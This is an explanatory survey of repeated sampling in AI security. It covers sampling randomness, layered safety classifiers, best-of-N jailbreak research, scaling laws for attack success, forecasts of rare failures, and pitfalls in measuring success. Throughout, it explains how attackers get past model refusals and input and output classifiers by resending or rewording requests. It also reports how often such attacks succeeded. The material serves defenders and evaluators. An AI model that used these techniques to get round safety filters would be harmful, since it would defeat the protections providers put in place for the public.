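# Repeated sampling in AI security: how retries help attackers and defenders

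## Why a second attempt can end differently from the first

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers to the same request. In repeated sampling, someone sends a request many times, or in many variants, and keeps the most useful answer. Programmers do this to get working code. It matters for security because companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a weapon, but a model that refuses once might comply if the person asks again. The company can use the same variation defensively by generating several answers out of the user's sight and releasing only one that looks safe.

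An attempt is one request to the defended system and the system's response. The value of a second attempt depends on what causes the variation between attempts and how much that variation affects whether the system refuses.

### Sampling, temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Engineers call this random pick sampling. Early picks strongly affect the rest of the answer because every later token depends on them. For example, an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal.

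Temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides each score by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities, so that a token i with score z_i gets

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, as a teaching page from the University of New Mexico illustrates. Suppose the model has only two possible openings, one leading to a refusal and the other to an answer, and the refusal scores higher by 3. At temperature 1, the model chooses the opening that leads to an answer about 4.7% of the time. At 0.5 that falls to about 0.25%, and at 1.5 it rises to about 12%. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the top-scoring token.

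A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate its random picks. The same seed gives the same picks, so a user who fixes the seed and every other setting should get the same text back. In its developer guide, *Advanced usage*, OpenAI promises only "mostly" the same output under those conditions, and Microsoft tries to reproduce the output but doesn't guarantee it.

Even at temperature 0, a service may not give the same output for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to servers processing many users' requests together in batches, whose size changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computer arithmetic rounds at each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Occasionally the difference changes which token scores highest, and the texts diverge from there.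 In the company's test, as tianpan.co (2026) reports it, 1,000 identical requests to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions, with the first divergence around the 103rd token. Engineers can remove the effect by keeping the order of the additions the same regardless of load.

On some services, users can't turn the randomness down, so an attacker gets variation by default. For example, AWS's model page *Claude Fable 5.1* states that temperature must be set to 1.0 or left unset.

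An attacker needs the model's decision to change, not just the wording of its refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each per model, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew responses with different labels.

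That range probably overstates what an attacker would gain. A move from refusal to a partial answer full of warnings counts as a change, and some of the changes came from inconsistency in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen rated 89% of them unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed with one another, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. For the Llama model, the share of requests with mixed labels rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1, but full compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the text became less coherent. The models were small and had no other safeguards around them, so the study shows that the decision can change between attempts, but not how often it would in a commercial service.

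### One request through a defended service

Commercial services usually add safety classifiers, separate models that block or pass a request or an answer. Microsoft, for example, runs both the user's prompt and the model's completion through a set of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, describes a similar setup with one classifier for the model's input and one for its output.

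A request for something the provider forbids first goes to the input classifier, which scores the text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. If the request gets through, the model may decline because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. If the model starts to answer, the output classifier checks the answer as it streams out and can cut it off partway.

An output classifier that checks only the answer is vulnerable because an attacker can ask for the answer in a disguised form that looks innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which first scores the request alone, then scores the answer together with the request, a batch of tokens at a time. To save money, a later version screens all traffic with a cheap classifier and passes only the suspicious part,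 about 10%, to a more accurate one.

What the attacker sees depends on where the request fails. When the model declines, the attacker gets ordinary text, often with a reason. When a classifier blocks the request, the attacker gets much less information. *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, describes a block before any output as an empty response with a refusal marker, a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation, though the policy area and explanation are sometimes blank. A block mid-answer leaves a partial response. Microsoft returns an error code and a notice that its filter caught the prompt. OpenAI may hold an answer back while it runs more checks, and if the answer fails them, the user sees no text.

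When a service blocks a request, the attacker often learns only that it was blocked. Anthropic's refusal format has no field for the classifier's score, which would show how close the request came to passing. A refusal in the model's own words is more informative, because it suggests that the request got past the input check.

An attempt succeeds only if it passes every stage, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one. Suppose a request has a 10% chance of passing the input classifier, the model then answers 5% of the time, and 20% of those answers pass the output classifier. The per-attempt success rate, the chance that a single attempt at a given goal succeeds, is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1%.

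Sending the same request again does not change the odds equally at all three stages. The input classifier gets the same text and will mostly reach the same verdict, so an attacker blocked there has to change the wording. The model generates a new answer each time, which gives the output classifier new text to score. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers that re-sending a refused request to the same model "usually results in another refusal", and recommends trying a different Claude model instead. That advice is sensible for a biologist whom the filter has stopped by mistake, but "usually" implies that some retries succeed, so an attacker with time for many attempts may well get an answer.

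### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training or filters should prevent. The attacker is a user who types inputs and reads the system's responses. Much of the research concerns universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a field, so the attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each question.

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email, and an AI agent (a model that can read such material and act on its user's behalf) may carry them out, for example by leaking data or sending money. Filters have to check this material too. Anthropic tells users in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that its checks review everything the model reads, including search results and files, so text the user never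 typed can trigger a block. Microsoft apparently treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as separate detection problems, since Din (2026) lists "Jailbreak" and "Indirect Prompt Attack" as distinct settings in an answer on the company's support forum.

Retries work for both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but they are less convenient for injection. A jailbreaker can try again in seconds, while someone who plants instructions has to wait for an agent to read them and may only be able to see whether the attack worked, for example whether a payment arrived.

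### The arithmetic of many attempts

Write p for the per-attempt success rate. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that each gives a fresh chance and does not merely replay an earlier one, then all N of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

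Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues derive the same expression in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and apply it to both solving mathematics problems and jailbreaking. The chance of at least one success grows quickly with repeated attempts, even when each attempt has a small chance of succeeding.

| Per-attempt success rate (p) | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
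| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

A defence that fails once in a hundred attempts is close to worthless against an attacker with 1,000 attempts. Cutting p by a factor of ten helps, but an attacker who can make ten times as many attempts gets back to almost the same overall chance of success, which is why 63% appears in both rows. When p is small, that chance depends roughly on the product of N and p. To keep it at 1% across 1,000 attempts, the defender would need to hold the attacker's per-attempt success rate to about one in 100,000.

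Success rates this low are hard to detect by testing. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 82% chance of producing no successes in 20 trials, so even Larsen's 20 responses per request could easily miss it, and an evaluation that asks each question once nearly always will.

The formula holds for one goal with a fixed p. In practice, p varies greatly from goal to goal, which changes the curve for a whole set of goals. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is a poor assumption when an attacker keeps sending identical text to a filter that gives the same verdict each time.

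Researchers studied this kind of growth as a way to make models more useful before they applied it to attacks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models many tries at math and programming problems and measured the share that at least one try solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250. The best single-try system at the time solved 43%. A much smaller model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of programming contest problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues point out that, in principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability above zero will solve every problem if it has unlimited tries.

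The gains were usable because tests could identify the correct programming answer. An attacker can often check results too, since a refusal is easy to tell from an answer, even if a good answer is harder to tell from a bad one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling against safety training by varying a forbidden request until a model gave a harmful response. A best-of-N attack repeats or varies a request up to N times and keeps the first success.

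An attacker who tries 1,000 times needs only one success, so the defender has to stop every attempt. Human testers working for Cunningham and colleagues sent 695,000 queries to a system with the older pair of classifiers and found 13 attacks that each got it to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in substantial detail. That is about one attack per 53,000 queries, a rate that would look negligible in most engineering but still produced serious failures over so many queries. The testers learned as they went, so their queries were not independent attempts and the formula does not strictly apply.

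Defenders can also use repeated sampling. For each request, a service may generate several answers, have a judge rate them, and release one that looks safe or none at all. How much this helps depends on the judge, and Brown and colleagues found that selecting a good answer can be much harder than generating one. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. Among the standard methods for selecting a single answer, the largest gain was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

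## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

Most research on how fast repeated attacks succeed starts from an experiment that Hughes and colleagues first released in December 2024. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set for jailbreaks, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each. Each attempt repeated the request with new random changes to its typography that left it readable. Another model graded the responses, and the attempts at a request stopped after the first success. Because 10,000 attempts give the grader many chances to err, the researchers also read every response it flagged. They counted partial help as a success.

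The measure was the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieves at least once within N attempts. The limit applies to each goal separately, so testing 159 goals at N = 10,000 could take 1.59 million requests.

With that many attempts, the attack succeeded on 89% of the goals against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single request per goal, with no changes to the text, succeeded on 0.6% against Claude (one goal out of 159) and on none against Gemini. Much of the gain against Claude and GPT-4o came in the first 100 attempts, which brought the success rates to 41% and 50% respectively. Those attempts cost $9 for the whole set of goals on GPT-4o. On the Gemini models, only 22% to 30% of the eventual successes came in the first 100 attempts.

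Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are history, but researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b).

When success is high, −log(ASR@N) is close to the share of goals on which every attempt so far has failed. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of attempts then divides that share by the same factor, 10^b. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while a varied a lot. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. But the forecasts were consistently too low for models that reached high success rates, an early hint that the true curve might be steeper than a power law.

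Attackers need fewer attempts when each one is more effective. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with another known jailbreak, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude fell from about 6,000 to 274.

### Why a set of goals holds out longer than a single goal

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that a power law is surprising here. If each attempt at a single goal succeeds with a fixed probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law.

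Both can be true because p differs between goals. Suppose that half of all goals have a p of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. After 10 attempts per goal, about 65% of the goals are still unachieved. That share falls to 33% after 100 attempts, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Within each group, the unachieved share falls exponentially, but each group needs ten times as many attempts as the one before. The overall share therefore halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with b of about 0.3.

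Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average over goals follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). So the slow growth at large N comes entirely from the very hard goals, and a smaller b means more goals are nearly impossible.

Their explanation also accounts for one exception, Llama 3 8B, a small open model against which success rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on every goal within the budget, so there were no very hard goals to slow the rise. Difficulty also seems to depend partly on the goal. When Hughes and colleagues ranked goals by how many attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

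The attack data don't quite fit the theory's assumptions. Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 independent attempts at each mathematics problem, but the jailbreaking runs sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the phrase "independent attempts" is "not fully correct" for the jailbreaking runs.

The power law describes success across a test set. For a single goal, the attacker's chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts, at a rate that depends on p, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. A few dozen attempts are enough for an easy goal. After hundreds of failures, the goal is probably a hard one, and the next hundred attempts are less likely to succeed than the first hundred seemed at the start.

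### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a tester should be able to measure the spread cheaply and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method they call SABER. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α+β). A small α piles goals up near zero. Averaging the single-goal formula over this distribution gives, for large N,

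ASR@N ≈ 1 − Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Here it only supplies a constant, and α does the work that b did in the power law: the larger it is, the faster the survivors disappear. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse in a remark about the budget an attacker needs, but their own formula contradicts the remark.)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The average p is then 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, but about 30% of the goals have a p below 1%, and about 12% have a p below 0.1%.

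| Attempts per goal (N) | ASR@N when difficulty varies | ASR@N if every goal had p = 9.1% | Chance that the next attempt breaks a surviving goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89% | about 100% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 96% | about 100% | 0.004% |

If all goals were equally hard, about one in 14,000 would remain unachieved after 100 attempts per goal. With the Beta spread in difficulty, 26% remain. Beyond 100 attempts, each tenfold increase divides the remaining share by about 2.5, so achieving 99% of the goals would take roughly 370,000 attempts per goal.

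The large-N formula fails badly for tiny budgets (at N = 1 it gives minus 69%), so the table uses the exact version. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives it as a product: the share of goals that survive N attempts is

∏ (β + i)/(α + β + i), for i from 0 to N − 1.

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails on a goal where the first i attempts have already failed. The last column comes from these factors. The attacker succeeds on the easy goals first, so the remaining goals are harder, even though the model doesn't get any better at refusing as the attack goes on.

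To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench goals, predicted ASR@1000, and then measured it. They repeated this for 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive forecast that takes each goal's observed success rate at face value. The naive forecast does badly because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. For the typographic attack on GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, measured success at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the naive forecast 77.2%. SABER's largest error was 6 points, for the same attack and model with the other judge. A few of the 12 cases were weak tests because success at 1,000 attempts was at or near 100%.

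The version that did best in these tests takes only α from the fit and starts from the success rate that the tester has actually measured at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

In the worked example, 26% of goals are still unachieved after 100 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves between 10% and 11%. Anchoring the forecast to a measurement makes it less sensitive to errors in β and to departures from the Beta shape. The forecast also works with fairly few goals. Using 80 goals instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9.

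The forecast still depends on an assumption that can't be checked with the test data. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per goal determine only n moments of the difficulty distribution (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ), however many goals the tester includes. Forecasts beyond n attempts therefore depend partly on the shape the forecaster chose for that distribution. For example, a goal with a p of one in 10,000 and a truly impossible goal will both usually show zero successes in 100 attempts, but over 10,000 attempts the first has a 63% chance of at least one success. If a test set had many impossible goals, the curve would flatten out below 100%, and the Beta forecast would be too high.

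In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, a single Beta distribution scored better than a mixture on a standard statistical criterion in 95% of fits to repeated tasks. This is some support for using a single Beta, but a good fit within the tested range is weak evidence about goals so hard that no attempt in the test succeeded, and those goals determine success at large N.

### What happens at very large budgets

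Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack breaks out of the power law. They sampled models repeatedly, with and without an optimised string of text added to the request. (They call the addition prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, so in the usual terms it's a jailbreak.) Without the string, the share of surviving goals fell as a power law. With it, some models showed an extra exponential factor:

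1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

The value of μ depends on the hardest goals. If some goals have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If the attack raises even the hardest goal to some minimum p, μ is roughly that minimum, and the exponential dominates once N exceeds about 1/μ. Suppose that, in the Beta example, every attempt at every goal had an additional 0.1% chance of success. At N = 1,000, the share of goals surviving would be 4% instead of 11%. At N = 10,000, it would be about two in a million instead of 4%.

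Halder and colleagues saw the crossover on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack. They explain the difference with a theoretical model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which a language model's possible answers fall into clusters, some of them unsafe. In this theory, a weak attack makes the unsafe clusters slightly more likely but leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong attack shifts so much probability to the unsafe clusters that no request remains almost perfectly safe.

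*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the crossover. Biroli attacked five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests per model. He separated two budgets that other researchers usually merge, the number of random variations of a request (N) and the number of completions drawn from each variation (M). One experiment drew 300 completions from each of 100 variations, and another drew one completion from each of 10,000.

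In Biroli's account, a goal has a fixed baseline barrier A, and each variation adds a random extra barrier H. A completion at temperature T succeeds with probability

p = e^(−(A + H/T)),

capped at 1. All completions of one variation share the same H. If an attacker draws a variation with a high barrier, re-sending it mostly wastes attempts, whereas a new variation draws a new H. The success rate over both budgets is then

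ASR@(N, M) = the average over goals of 1 − [the average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N.

While the number of completions per variation (M) is small, doubling it helps as much as doubling the number of variations (N), and only the product N × M matters. In Biroli's fits, the returns from raising M start to diminish somewhere between 2 and 15 completions for the four safety-trained models. Consistent with this, Hughes and colleagues had earlier re-sent text variations that had already worked once and found that only about 30% of the responses were harmful. The variation clearly matters, since plain requests almost never worked, but it doesn't determine whether a given attempt succeeds.

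This account describes a model with five numbers: the average and spread of the baseline barrier, the average and spread of the goals' susceptibility to variation, and the correlation between the two. Predicted success at large N with one completion each depends mainly on the combined barriers following a bell curve across goals. This makes extremely hard goals scarcer than under a Beta distribution, so the power-law exponent rises roughly in proportion to log N instead of staying fixed. Biroli measured an exponent of about 0.1 at N = 2, which means that ten times as many attempts would remove only a fifth of the remaining goals. The exponent passed 2, enough for a tenfold increase to remove 99% of them, somewhere between N = 100 and N = 1,000.

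Biroli then fitted both the five-number model and the Beta model to runs with at most 100 variations. On predictions up to N = 10,000, the five-number model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 in the share of survivors, and the Beta model by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two models tested. The main judge in these experiments was poor. A human check on one model agreed with only 14% of the responses the judge had called harmful. But the five-number model was still more accurate when Biroli repeated the comparison with a better judge and with a rule that required both judges to agree.

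Biroli attributes the crossover to the finite size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest goal. After enough attempts to break nearly all the others, the survivor curve is just the curve for that goal, and a single goal's curve is always exponential. Biroli checked this explanation by computing the curve for random subsets of the goals. The crossover came later in larger subsets, as expected if it depends on the difficulty of the hardest goal in the set.

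| Account | Survivors at large N | Effect of ten times more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Power law with a fixed exponent | Divides survivors by the same factor each time (about 2.5 when α = 0.4) |
| Halder and colleagues, strong attack on a weak model | Power law, then exponential | Almost no survivors once N is well past 1/μ |
| Biroli | Power law with a rising exponent | Divides survivors by a growing factor, until one hardest goal dominates the test set |

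Biroli has the better evidence on this question, because the experiment ran to 10,000 variations per goal and the subset test separates the two explanations of the crossover. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models were small and most of the variations were random noise added to the model's internal representation of the request, which a customer of a commercial service can't do. Biroli reports that the structure also holds for typographic changes. The near-straight line for GPT-Turbo-4.5 is also inconclusive, since a slowly rising exponent looks constant over a limited range.

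Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of the Llama 3 8B exception is close to Biroli's, because in both cases the attack runs out of hard goals. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a small test will make a defence look better at large N than it is, and the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues missed in that direction. Attack success does not level off below 100% under any of these accounts, but they differ over how many attempts the last few percent of goals require.

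### Why the better attack can change with the budget

Comparing attacks or defences by their success rate on a single attempt, as people often do, can be misleading if the attacker can retry. Feng and colleagues tested the typographic attack and ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial additions to a request, on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM did better on a single attempt, but the typographic attack had overtaken it by N = 15. At N = 1,000, the typographic attack's success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

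ASR@1 is the average of p over all goals, so a few very easy goals can raise it a lot. ASR@N at large N depends on how many goals have a p near zero. For example, one attack might work half the time on half of the goals and almost never on the rest, while a second works 5% of the time on every goal. The first has an ASR@1 of 25%, compared with 5% for the second. The second overtakes it at the 14th attempt, and by the 100th it has achieved 99% of the goals while the first remains at about 50%. A tester who ranked the two by ASR@1 would therefore focus on the attack that is weaker over many attempts.

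*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal, on the open model Vicuna-7B. An attack that keeps rewording the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for an attack built on fictional scenarios, but the rewording attack could use up to 25 responses per goal and the fictional one only a single response. With at most five responses per goal each, the fictional attack led by 66% to 16%. This case is less clean than the one from Feng and colleagues because the change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts. With 50 goals and no repeat runs, the exact gap may also be unreliable.

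A defence's advantage on single attempts can also disappear over many attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two defences on the open model Gemma-2-9B with 100 harmful goals. A self-check defence, in which the protected model itself judges whether a request is harmful, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. A separate safety classifier stopped 95.6%, so it let through more than 20 times as many. After 100 attempts per goal, the self-check defence had lost 12 goals and the classifier had lost 10. That difference is too small to call the classifier better, but the self-check defence no longer had an advantage. The classifier's failures must have been concentrated on a few goals that the attack broke repeatedly. Those repeated successes don't raise ASR@N, which counts a goal as lost after the first success.

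Two attacks can also have similar success rates after many attempts even when one is much more likely to work on a single try. Zhang and colleagues found that, with no defence in place, disguising the request as computer code worked on about half of all attempts against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 11% for typographic changes. At N = 100, the two attacks succeeded on 95% and 89% of goals. The choice between them would still matter a great deal to an attacker who pays for each attempt or expects a ban after the fifth. A success rate at any single N is therefore a poor summary, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers report success across a range of values of N.

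### Forecasting rare failures among many users

Before releasing a model, a company may test it on a few thousand requests, but the public will send billions, and each one is in effect another draw. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to use the small test to predict how bad the worst of those billions will be.

Their starting point is that a refusal contains less information than the probability of a refusal. Two requests might both fail when the tester tries them once, though one would succeed once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. So Jones and colleagues measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a deployment consists of n requests with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

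1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which is the retry formula with a different p for every attempt. This risk can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones. The method estimates how extreme they will be by extrapolating from a smaller test. For each test request, it computes a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. It then plots the ten highest scores, each against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least that high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, suggests that these points will lie near a straight line under fairly general conditions. Extending the line gives an estimate of the probability for a one-in-100,000 request from a test of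 only 1,000.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, for two Claude models and their versions without safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a release look safer than it is.

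A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some predictions missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests also took a shortcut by measuring the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which a tester can compute without sampling any text. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

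The forecast's larger weakness is its assumption that requests after release will resemble those in the test. That's reasonable for ordinary users if the company has run a trial with real traffic. But attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and Jones and colleagues say they didn't study this. Their figures are better read as a forecast of what a large number of users who don't adapt their requests will come across by chance than as a limit on what a determined attacker can get.

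Plain sampling also takes many samples to measure very small probabilities, since 500 samples will usually miss a response that occurs once in 10,000 tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to use fewer with a method called importance sampling. The tester alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, samples from that version, and corrects for how much less likely the original model was to write the same text. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The tester needs access to the model's internals, which a company has for its own models. An outside attacker usually lacks that access and would need many thousands of attempts to get the same estimate.

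## What counts as a new attempt and as a success

ASR@N is meaningful only if the N attempts were distinct and the recorded successes were real. Researchers have found repeats counted as new attempts and failures counted as successes, both in their own experiments and in one another's.

### When a repeated request is a new attempt

Attempts can be independent because the attacker changes the request each time or because the model or its defence makes random choices. If the request stays the same and the system always responds to it in the same way, a hundred attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

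Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own work. One of their two attacks used a fixed template, so it sent the same text 100 times for each goal. They had also set the target model's temperature to 0 and fixed the seed. The 100 responses therefore differed only because of how the server batched requests, the effect that Thinking Machines described. Every response was a real output of the model, so reading them didn't reveal the problem. But the success rate at 100 attempts reflected variation in server load, not what an attacker could gain by searching.

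They noticed only when they counted the distinct requests the attack had sent for each goal and found just one. An audit of 95 sets of results found the same fault in several earlier rounds of the project. They then raised the temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran the whole experiment.

Zhang and colleagues now recommend counting the distinct responses among the N attempts at each goal, taking the median over goals and dividing it by N. In their corrected main results, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. Thinking Machines' 1,000 identical requests, which produced 80 different completions, would score 0.08. A low score can have a harmless cause, because a classifier that blocks every request returns the same notice each time, and a model that refuses firmly may use almost the same words. A low score is therefore a reason to examine the data more closely, not to reject it automatically.

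A high score doesn't prove independence either. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. Resending a request can evidently produce a good deal of new wording, even if the model never comes close to changing its decision to refuse.

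Replayed attempts also distort forecasts. Feng and colleagues assume that every attempt draws a new request, response and judge verdict. In a replayed run, most goals would have either nearly 100 successes or none. A forecast fitted to those results would predict almost no gain from further attempts, making the defence look much better against retries than it is.

### Probes that reach the classifier

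Re-sending the same request counts as a new attempt against the model but mostly not against the input classifier, which usually makes the same decision about the same wording. Suppose the classifier passes 10% of the possible wordings of a request, and the model answers 20% of the requests that get through. A single attempt with a randomly chosen wording then has a 2% chance of success. An attacker who picks one wording and sends it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because there is a 90% chance that the classifier blocks that wording every time. Picking a new wording at random for each of the 100 attempts raises the chance to about 87%.

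Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that an attack's success against a classifier depends on how many independent probes reach its decision boundary, the line between what it passes and what it blocks, rather than on N. They tested this on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, with and without Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta. Each figure below is the number of goals, out of 100, that the attack achieved at least once in 100 attempts.

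| Request | No defence | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, identical each time | 52 | 5 |
| Plain, reworded each time | 69 | 52 |
| Disguised, identical each time | 95 | 13 |
| Disguised, reworded each time | 99 | 57 |

Rewording the disguised request added 44 goals with the classifier present (95% interval 34 to 54) and only four without it, so nearly all of the benefit must have come from getting past the classifier. Rewording the plain request also helped against the model alone, but it helped much more against the classifier.

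The classifier's verdicts on the identical disguised requests fit this explanation. It passed all 100 copies for 10 goals, some for only four, and none for 86. Only 2.6% of the requests with typographic changes passed, compared with 13.2% of the disguised ones, but at least one passed for 53 goals, compared with 14. The model still refused most of the typographically changed requests that passed the classifier, and just 16 of the 53 goals ended in a harmful answer, compared with 13 of the 14 for the disguised requests.

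A change to a request's text seems to make it a new probe only if it affects something that the particular classifier responds to. The rewording and typographic attacks each used about 100 distinct texts per goal. Llama Guard 3 let at least one text through for 86 goals under rewording and 53 under typographic changes, while WildGuard did so for 67 and 93, respectively. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that rewording would do better against both classifiers. Before choosing a classifier, a defender can measure how it responds to each kind of change by counting the goals for which at least one request gets through, which doesn't require a judge.

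Defenders would like to limit an attacker to a single probe by cleaning up each request before the classifier sees it. Zhang and colleagues put such a step in front of WildGuard, but it undid only one of the three kinds of typographic change, and all 100 versions of each request remained distinct. With some defences, such as a self-check, an attacker can also get a different verdict by re-sending the same text.

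### How judge errors accumulate

Someone or something also has to decide which responses are harmful, and every additional response is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels as harmful. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among N harmless responses is

1 − (1 − f)^N,

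which Nguyen and colleagues point out is the retry formula again. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5% sounds excellent. After 100 harmless responses to a goal, it has a 39% chance of having recorded a success, and after 1,000 the chance is 99%.

Errors inflate the overall success rate less when they cluster on certain goals. If the same 0.5% average came from a 5% error rate on a tenth of the goals and none on the rest, 100 attempts would produce false successes on about 10% of goals instead of 39%. But those goals would be counted as successes in almost every repeat of the experiment, so repeating it would not reveal the errors.

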